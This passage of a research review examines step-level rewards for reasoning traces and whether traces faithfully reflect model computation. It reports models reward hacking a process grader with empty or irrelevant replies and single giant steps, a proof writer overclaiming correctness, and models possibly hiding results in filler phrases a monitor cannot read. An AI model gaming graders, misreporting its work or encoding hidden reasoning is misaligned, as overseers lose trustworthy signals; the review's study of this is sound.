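Cheng and colleagues' experiments support DeepSeek on this point. The PRM they trained on the human labels in PRM800K was good at choosing solutions. Given 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it chose a correct answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. Its ProcessBench score was 57.5, slightly above the 56.5 of the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on the same labels.

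They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems. In the mixed runs, the model also got a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, using the best saved version of each model:

| Reward | How step scores combine | Average score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.5% | – |
| Answers only | – | 48.3% | Stable |
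| PRM only | Sum | – | Collapsed at step 25 |
| PRM and some answers | Sum | – | Collapsed at step 25 |
| PRM only | Soft minimum | 49.3% | Reward hacking at step 270 |
| PRM and some answers | Soft minimum | 53.3% | Stable |

By step 80, the models trained on sums averaged about 30%, worse than before training. The soft minimum only delayed the failure. At step 270, the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step based only on the text so far, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if the model then stops. Every run that used only the PRM ended in reward hacking.

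A PRM can rank solutions well and still fail in this way because it scores different text in training than in ranking. Suppose one output in 100,000 is an empty reply that the PRM scores highly. A set of 1,024 solutions to rank would include such a reply only about 1% of the time. Cheng and colleagues sampled 512 traces per training step, or about 138,000 by step 270, so at least one such reply would probably appear. Training would then make these replies more common in later batches. A ranking test uses solutions from a model that has not trained against the PRM, so it is weak evidence of how well the PRM will score solutions from a model that has.

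The researchers ran into another failure when they changed the baseline. They subtracted the average step reward of the other traces from each step's reward, which penalized traces with more steps. The model learned to put its whole solution into one enormous step, so the PRM had no separate steps to judge.

Rewarding some right answers helped, but less than the 53.3% average suggests. Most of the lead comes from AMC23, a set of competition problems. The mixed run scored 82.5% on it, while the PRM-only and answer-only runs each scored 60.0%. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0% for the mixed reward, 45.4% for the PRM alone and 45.3% for answers alone. On two other base models, the mixed reward led by about 2 to 4 points. The clearer benefit was speed, since training with the PRM took about 30% as many training steps as answer-only training to reach the same MATH500 accuracy. Cheng and colleagues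 do not report whether the traces became more valid.

An answer check does not fully protect training either. In a run on another model, with the PRM's reward doubled, the model began producing long, highly repetitive solutions with correct answers at step 361. These solutions passed the answer check, and the PRM had not learned to penalize repetition. Training collapsed by step 365.

### Matching a reference solution

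One way to avoid a learned grader is to compare steps with a known solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, did this for Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, whose problems come with worked solutions. A step counts as correct if its result matches the expected intermediate calculation. The process reward is the share of correct steps, with a penalty if the trace has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The full reward is

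$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They trained five versions with GRPO, changing only *λ*, and measured answer accuracy on all 1,319 test problems. For three of the versions, they also examined traces on 45 problems of varying difficulty:

| *λ* | Right answers | Valid traces | Deviation from reference length, in steps | Steps matching the reference |
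|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.49 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.49 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – | – | – |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.64 | 77% |

Training with only the process reward gave the best answers but the worst traces. Contrary to the paper's abstract, its table shows that process-only training produced fewer valid steps than outcome-only training, and traces further from the reference length. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in the process-only traces. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the length of these traces caused the contradictions.

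Process-only training also produced the lowest share of matching steps, which is odd because the reward measured something close to this. The sample may be too small to be representative, since 22% of 45 traces is only 10, compared with 18 for outcome-only training. The paper also reports only one training run for each reward. The 10-point accuracy gap is therefore only suggestive, and the differences in validity are even weaker evidence.

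The process reward may have improved accuracy partly because it gives partial credit. A 0.5-billion-parameter model will fail many problems in all five of its attempts, and an answer-only reward then provides no signal. The process reward can still give a higher score to an attempt that matches more of the reference steps than the others. The last step of a reference solution also usually contains the answer, so the "process only" reward still depended partly on answers.

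A model can also exploit this standard by stopping early. If the share counts only the steps that the model writes, a trace for the egg problem that stops after "4 × 6 = 24" gets full marks for its one step. Adding a small outcome reward encourages the model to finish the problem, which may be why *λ* = 0.9 produced better traces. Comparing steps with a reference also penalizes other valid methods.

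### Rewarding proofs that Lean accepts

A proof checker can accept any valid method. *VeriLogic*, by Chen and colleagues, uses Lean to reward parts of a model's response to logic problems in which it must judge a statement true, false or unknown. The model writes three sections before its final answer. In one it argues that the statement is true and includes a Lean proof, in another it does the same for the statement's negation, and in the other it argues that the premises don't determine whether the statement is true.

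The whole response gets a reward for the right answer and the right format. Each section also gets a local reward with up to three parts:

- whether its verdict agrees with the known answer
- whether Lean accepts its proof (the "unknown" section has none)
- whether its verdict agrees with the proof result and the final answer

Suppose the model correctly labels the statement true, but its proof fails. The section containing the argument for "true" gets credit for its verdict, but not for the proof or consistency. The method compares each section's local reward with the local rewards for the same section in the other sampled responses, and applies the resulting advantage only to that section's tokens.

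These are the average accuracies of Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks, all with problems already translated into Lean:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.00% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.94% |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 92.70% |
| The same, with local rewards | 93.67% |
| The same, with local rewards spread over the whole response | 90.76% |
| The same, with local rewards for "true" and "false" swapped | 72.75% |

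Local rewards raised accuracy by 0.97 points, a small gain for a test of 1,700 problems. Random rewards produced most of the gain seen with ordinary GRPO, so rewarding right answers accounted for little of it. The evidence that the placement of rewards matters is more convincing, because accuracy fell by about 20 points when each section received the credit meant for its opposite.

The complete system reaches 96.53%, but it also lets the model repair failed proofs up to three times using Lean's error messages. These repairs raise the share of proofs that pass from 42.3% to 76.4%. Because they happen at test time, this rise does not show that the step rewards taught the model to write valid proofs. Chen and colleagues do not report how proof validity changed during training.

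Lean also checks only the formal proof, so the prose in a section can contain errors that its proof does not. The ProverQA experiment described earlier gives better evidence that rewards based on a prover's checks improve steps, although it relied on a model judge.

### Retraining the grader along with the writer

DeepSeek itself returned to learned graders for problems that ask for a proof, where there may be no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. The grader lists any problems it finds and then gives the whole proof one of three scores:

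- 1 if it is complete and rigorous, with every step justified
- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but there are minor errors or omitted details
- 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap

This standard depends on the steps but doesn't require anyone to divide the proof into them, which avoids DeepSeek's difficulty with defining a step. It also means the writer's reward doesn't indicate which step was wrong.

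Mathematical experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the grader learned to match their scores through reinforcement learning. Its reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* was the expert's score and *s′* was its own. The grader could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the researchers trained a second grader to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the result of this check. The second grader's rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores stayed equally accurate.

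The proof writer then trained against the grader. It also had to assess its own proof, because an earlier version tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. The writer's reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where *s* is now the grader's score for the proof, *s′* is the writer's own score, and *m* is the second grader's mark for the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format got nothing. With *m* = 1, the reward works out as follows:

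| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure earns more than hiding it, but a correct proof earns much more than either.

As the writer improved, it produced proofs whose flaws a single reading might miss. The researchers had the grader analyse each new proof many times and used the second grader to check the reported problems. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, that score became the label. If no analysis found a real problem, the label was 1. The researchers discarded the other proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labelling, and in checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The grader then trained on the new labels, so the standard used to score the writer kept changing.

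In November 2025, the resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores are good evidence that the final proofs were valid. They don't show how much the reward contributed, because the system also used a large search. It began with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

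Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems without this search. But they scored that test with their own grader, which the model had been trained to satisfy, so the comparison is weak. They don't report a run with a fixed grader, so it's unclear how much the retraining helped prevent reward hacking.

### Keeping the trace from the grader

Some developers keep graders from seeing the reasoning trace during reinforcement learning because they worry that pressure on the trace's content can make it less informative.

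This conflicts with process supervision only if the trace itself is graded. DeepSeekMath-V2's model can reason at length before it writes its final response, but the grader's prompt contains only the problem and the written solution. The steps of the proof are therefore graded strictly, while the earlier reasoning can include guesses and dead ends without lowering the score. R1's training separated the trace from the graded text less fully, since its safety and language rewards both depended on the trace.

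Grading the trace itself can provide a signal when every final answer is wrong, and can discourage false steps whose errors happen to cancel out. Training was faster in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which is evidence that the extra signal is useful. But their PRM-only runs show how readily a model can learn to tailor its steps to the grader. If that happens, a high step score no longer shows that the reasoning is sound, and a developer who reads the trace to find mistakes may learn less from it.

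A written solution offers a compromise for problems with short answers too. In the egg problem, a developer could leave the trace ungraded, ask the model for a worked solution after it, and reward the steps of that solution. This would still put some indirect pressure on the trace, because the same model writes both. A valid solution also wouldn't assure the developer that the trace was valid.

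## Does a valid trace show what the model computed?

The checks described so far apply only to the text of a trace, while faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model. A valid trace is therefore weak evidence about the computation behind an answer. The evidence is stronger on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its working, and stronger still if changing a step changes the answer in the way a reader would predict. Experiments on real models give mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

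### Same text, different computation

Suppose three models are given the problem about Ana's pens, and each writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10" and answers 10. The first model works out the answer while it processes the question, and would answer 10 whatever steps it wrote. The second can't do both operations at once, so it writes the 12 and then uses it to get 10. The third has seen the answer in a hint, as in STaR's rationalization, and writes steps that lead to it.

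A checker that reads only the problem and the text must give all three cases the same verdict, because its input is the same each time. This applies to both human labellers and Lean. A stricter checker wouldn't help, since the text doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the cases.

An invalid trace doesn't show what the model computed either. Puduppully and colleagues point out that such a trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that their iGSM experiments don't measure faithfulness.

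This argument shows that validity can't prove faithfulness, but validity could still be evidence of it. If models that write valid traces for some kind of problem usually rely on them, a valid trace is a reason to expect that the model relied on it. Finding out whether they do requires experiments on the models or an argument about what the network can do.

### Long calculations have to pass through the text

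One such argument is based on the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use results only from the layers below it, for the current token and earlier ones. To bring a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write it as a token, which then becomes part of the input. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the stack allows, the model must therefore write some intermediate results into the text.

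Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something interpretable, such as a written token. They break the network into operations on at most two numbers. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding four numbers has a depth of 2 and adding *n* numbers has a depth of about log<sub>2</sub> *n*.

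For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. The length of the text, *T*, makes little difference. The bound for the largest model is

$$11322 + 20\log_2 T$$

so doubling the text adds only 20. The bound would be much higher if the model fed its internal state back into itself instead of writing tokens. With 1,000 of these unwritten "thoughts", it would be roughly 1,000 times as high.

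The bounds are far above what the problem about Ana's pens requires, so we can't use the argument to draw conclusions about easy problems. Much of the depth of 11,662 is used to add up long lists of numbers, so it doesn't correspond to 11,662 steps of arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may be far less efficient than the theory allows.

The iGSM results give a better idea of where written steps become necessary. The model trained without traces could handle problems with about five operations, but at 20 it did barely better than always answering 0. The model trained on clean traces still got most answers right at 20, so its answers there very probably depended on something in the text it wrote.

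Larger models do not automatically escape this limit. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that depth has grown slowly across open models, mostly in line with the number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But a more capable model may do more with the same depth.

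### Tokens without their usual meaning

The depth argument shows that information has to pass through the tokens, but a reader may not be able to see what it is. A model could write "Let's see" when an intermediate result is even and "Let me think" when it is odd, then use the phrase later in the calculation. A reader would see only a filler phrase. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can support codes a monitor couldn't detect, and they expect that a model could eventually be fine-tuned to use one.

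Even an ordinary token shows only part of the computation. A written "12" gives a value but not the method that produced it. If a task needs slightly more depth than one forward pass allows, a few tokens may be enough to carry the result, and the rest of the trace may contribute nothing.

Text can also help a model without carrying any results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 paper in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. This is consistent with the depth argument because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the model's first layer. Like the filler tokens discussed earlier, they can only provide extra parallel computation.

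The main reason to expect tokens to have their usual meaning is that models learn language by predicting text that people wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a natural language prior. Reinforcement learning also rewards models for writing whatever leads to right answers. The researchers judge that reinforcement learning has shaped traces less than the original training so far, but say that this could change if developers scale it up.

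Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave that second influence out of their measure. They count a token as interpretable if the model learned it from human-understandable data and its developers have not since turned it into another kind of signal. The token still counts after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the trace illegible in practice. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training starts, but people may still be unable to follow the trace even when the depth is low.

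The small maze models never learned human language, so their success with swapped traces is weaker evidence about larger models, which have a natural language prior.

### Changing the trace to see if the answer changes

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a trace by altering the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its traces were short, with four sentences on average. They used four tests:

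1. **Early answering.** Cut the trace after each sentence and make the model answer from there. If it already gives its eventual answer, the remaining sentences probably didn't determine it.
2. **Adding mistakes.** Replace one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
3. **Paraphrasing.** Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have contained a code.
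4. **Filler tokens.** Replace the trace with dots. If accuracy is still better than with no trace, the model may be benefiting from computation that the trace doesn't show.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

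These are the results of the first two tests on five of the tasks. The scores are roughly the average share of answers that changed, so 0 means that the trace made no difference:

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
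| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the school science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer with or without the trace. On algebra, where it did badly without a trace, its answer often depended on the trace. On LogiQA, the model also relied on the trace, even though the trace hardly improved its accuracy.

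Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the trace with dots did not raise accuracy and that paraphrasing it left accuracy about the same. They therefore saw no sign that the model used the extra tokens for hidden computation or hid information in the trace's wording. But this model came before large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, so the result may not apply to current models. They also found that larger models relied less on their traces for most tasks, which would make sense if larger models can do more without writing.

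Lanham and colleagues don't treat a pass as proof of faithfulness, since each test rules out only one kind of failure. Suppose a tester changes the last line about Ana's pens to "12 − 2 = 9" and the model answers 9. The model must have used that line, but the result doesn't show how it got the 10 in the original trace. It could have worked out the answer at the start, written steps leading to it and then copied it from the last line. The early answering test might reveal this.

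A failed test can also mislead. If the model still answers 10 after the change, it may not have used the trace, or it may have processed the false line and corrected it. A stricter test would check whether the answer changes to the one the mistake implies. For iGSM, a program could calculate that answer.

Another kind of test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes traces that failed the hint test, replaces each with a single "...", and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. The hint test requires a faithful trace to name everything that influenced the answer, while the replacement test requires only that the answer depend on the trace, so a trace can fail the first and pass the second.

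Later work has applied similar tests to longer traces. To measure causal importance during GRPO, Yu and colleagues cut the trace at every token instead of every sentence. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little causal effect on the answer.

### When does the model settle on an answer?

Cutting a trace forces the model to answer early, which it would not normally do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, instead look for the answer in the model's internal activity as it writes the trace. They use the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to its intermediate states to see which token each state makes most likely. They count the model as committed once the right answer has a probability above 0.3, then check whether the trace has already stated that answer.

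Their score is the share of steps at which the model and the text agree on whether the answer has been reached. Suppose a trace has five steps, the model commits to an answer at step 2, and the text first gives that answer at step 5. They agree at step 1, where neither has the answer, and at step 5, where both do, so the score is two out of five, or 40%.

Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, agreement averaged 61.9%. It varied much more between tasks than between models, from 91.4% for one model on a set of logic problems to 4.4% for another on ProsQA, a planning task. In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the probability of the answer was hardly changing while the model kept writing. They call these confabulated steps. Their categories overlap, and they don't claim the steps are useless.

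The score measures when an answer becomes available, which is only part of faithfulness. Someone who sees at once that Ana has 10 pens left may still write out both calculations, and they can accurately explain why the answer is 10. A good derivation usually gives its answer last, so it will score badly if the model can predict the answer before the derivation reaches it. The threshold is also low for questions with only two options, where a guess gives each option a probability of about 0.5.

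The interventions are better evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of purely confabulated steps with text from elsewhere, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when they cut the trace at a confabulated step than when they cut it at a random one. This result is less convincing because confabulated steps probably come later on average, so cutting there removes less of the trace.

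To test whether the internal signal mattered, they removed the component corresponding to the answer. In one model, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases. But the test used only 20 problems, and the reported figure is for the intervention strength that had the largest effect.

Training on reasoning traces did not consistently improve the timing. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had agreement 10.6 points lower than the Qwen2.5 model it started from. Agreement was 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and about the same at 7 billion. At 32 billion, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, while strong contradictions between the internal answer and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

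Agreement also tended to be lower where traces improved accuracy most, though the correlation is only moderate (−0.42) and depends heavily on ProsQA. This is surprising if useful traces should also be faithful.

### Which steps help?

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple, 2026) measures how much each part of a trace improves the chance of success. It defines the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the right answer from there, and estimates it from 128 continuations. This is the value function again, so it measures expected success, not whether the steps are valid.

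They looked for four patterns in traces that reached right answers to AIME 2024 problems:

| Model | Steady rise | Sharp rise (insight) | Very late rise | Sharp fall (tangent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 0% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 5% | 40% |

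Some sharp rises came at steps a mathematician would also consider important, such as noticing a symmetry. Others were hard to explain. In one trace, Qwen2.5-1.5B got through most of the difficult part with little increase in potential, then gained far more from what looked like an easy calculation. Flat stretches are also hard to interpret. A long multiplication may not change the potential if the model always gets it right, but the model may still need to write it out.

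Bachmann and colleagues link very late rises to guessing. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B followed a long tangent, then gave the right answer and wrote that its earlier reasoning didn't support it. A strict grader would reject this trace as a derivation. But if the model was guessing, that statement accurately described what it did.

They also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's trace. As little as 20% of it was enough for a weaker model to start solving problems it had previously failed. This worked even between different model families, as when Qwen3-0.6B continued traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The result suggests that the trace helps through meaning both models learned, since a model from another family should not benefit much from a private code. It doesn't show how the stronger model produced the text.

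### Do short solutions show planning?

Some claims about what a model computed rely on the form of its trace. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), in which Ye and colleagues introduced iGSM, presents evidence that models trained on iGSM problems learn to reason and plan. Some of the evidence comes from probes of the models' internal activity, and some comes from the solutions themselves, which are usually the shortest possible and calculate only the quantities needed to answer the question. A model that writes such solutions seems to have worked out which quantities are needed before it starts writing.

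Puduppully and colleagues challenge the second inference. The training traces also contain only necessary steps, so the model may be copying their form. When the researchers trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its traces for 15-operation problems were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the original model. Since 37.8% of those problems contained no unnecessary quantities, the new model left out the unnecessary quantities in only about 4% of the problems that had any.

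Another problem is that each question asks for the quantity at the end of the main chain of calculations, such as the number of organs per salt marsh in the manatee problem. A model that always calculated towards the end of the chain would look as if it were selecting what the question needs.

To separate these possibilities, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, a test that Ye and colleagues had also used. If the manatee question asks for glands per manatee instead, the model no longer needs the number of organs per manatee or per marsh. They also made a wider set of problems with more irrelevant facts. These are the results for problems that originally needed 20 operations:

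| Problems | Question | Right answers | Right-answer traces with unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| Standard | Changed | 86.9% | 3.7% |
| Wider | Original | 67.6% | 1.3% |
| Wider | Changed | 76.3% | 9.6% |

Adding irrelevant facts made little difference, but changing the question led to more unnecessary steps. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities came from the original chain, though the chain supplied only 18% to 28% of those available. The model was still partly working through the question it had been trained to answer.

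Puduppully and colleagues' conclusion that minimality "fails" when the question changes seems too strong, since even in the worst case about 90% of traces with right answers contained no unnecessary steps. But this rate doesn't prove that the model planned, because it could work along the usual chain and stop when it reaches the quantity in the question. A better test would count only problems where this shortcut would produce unnecessary steps. These experiments also don't address Ye and colleagues' probes, which examine the model itself.

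### Reading correctness inside the model

A probe can find information in a model's activity even if the model doesn't use it. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* with a version of Countdown. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch to search for a solution and to mark explicitly whenever it went back to an earlier position.

Their probes predicted whether the final answer would be right and whether the target was still reachable without going back, neither of which is the same as validity. In the earlier Countdown example, with the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, "6 − 4 = 2" and "6 × 4 = 24" are both legal first moves, but only the second leaves numbers that can make 30.

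The probes for final answers became more accurate as the trace progressed, reaching an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. Some of that rise may be because the model has written most of the search by then.

Nwadike and colleagues then pushed the model's activity in the directions associated with correctness to see whether it would solve more problems, but it didn't do so consistently. In one of the best cases, the change corrected five of 256 answers and made three others wrong. Even directions optimized to produce right answers gave no reliable benefit. The interventions did change the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, so they had some effect on the computation.

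This is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't always give a useful way to control the model. It doesn't show that the model ignores the information, which it might use in a more complicated way than a single direction can capture. The paper also gives 425 as an example of a target that can't be made from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, but 450 − (10 × 3 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. This error may not affect the experiment's labels, which presumably came from a program.

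Nwadike and colleagues argue that Ye and colleagues' probes are also limited because they examine only the last layer. By that point, the network has done nearly all its computation for the next token, so the probes show little about how earlier layers used the information.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each reasoning step, which maps how the model's internal features influenced one another and the output. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the graphs of correct steps from those of incorrect ones. The structure of the graphs strongly predicted errors, and changing individual features corrected some faulty reasoning.

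Unlike a checker that reads only text, this method could give different results for two models that write the same words. But the classifier predicts whether a step is correct, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the text describes the model's computation. The interventions are closer to direct evidence. The patterns also differed considerably between kinds of task, so a classifier trained on arithmetic might not work on logic.

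### Do traces have a dependable meaning?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) make the best-known sceptical case in their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, where they prefer the term "derivational trace". They accept that writing a trace improves accuracy and that some passages may be interpretable. But they argue that this interpretability may be accidental, because models imitate how people write when they solve problems, and that readers can't rely on it to judge an answer. They do not object to research on how the tokens help the model.

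Besides the experiments with invalid and swapped traces, they point to trace length. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for an empty grid, where A\* would need almost no search. They also cite a study in which people who saw a trace were more likely to trust the answer, whether or not it was right.

They are less convincing about DeepSeek-R1's "aha" moments. They argue that the word can't mark a sudden internal change, because the model's next input differs by only one token. But Bachmann and colleagues found that the chance of success can jump within a short stretch of text, and Li and colleagues found shifts in the model's internal answer that didn't appear in the text. Sudden changes do happen, although a word like "aha" may be a poor guide to when they happen.

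As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that raises the chance of a right answer:

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{task} + \text{trace}) > P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{task})$$

They describe this idea as speculative. It fits the results with dots and swapped traces, since it doesn't require the added text to make sense. But it doesn't explain why some texts help and others don't. On long iGSM problems, clean traces helped a great deal and swapped ones did not, so the content must matter there.

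Other researchers consider traces imperfect but informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests in which models had to write out their reasoning to do well, and then struggled to hide it from a monitor. Li and colleagues conclude that a trace shouldn't count as a step-by-step report of when the answer formed, but they don't conclude that long traces are empty. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further in a Quanta Magazine article, saying that the company's model reasons as a human would and that anyone can confirm this by reading its trace for a recent proof. The article notes that OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary.

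OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their main reasoning models, so outside researchers can't readily edit or truncate them. Nearly all the evidence here comes from open models or small ones trained for a single task. This evidence supports Kambhampati and colleagues' warning against assuming that a plausible trace is faithful, but not the stronger conclusion that traces are uninformative, especially on problems that a model can't solve without them.

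The disagreement matters for training. If readable traces have no dependable meaning, developers lose little by letting models reason in whatever form gives the best answers, including internal vectors that don't correspond to words. Kambhampati and colleagues consider this promising. But reasoning in such vectors would also remove the limit on how much a model can compute without writing anything readable. That limit is the main reason to expect long traces to contain part of the calculation.
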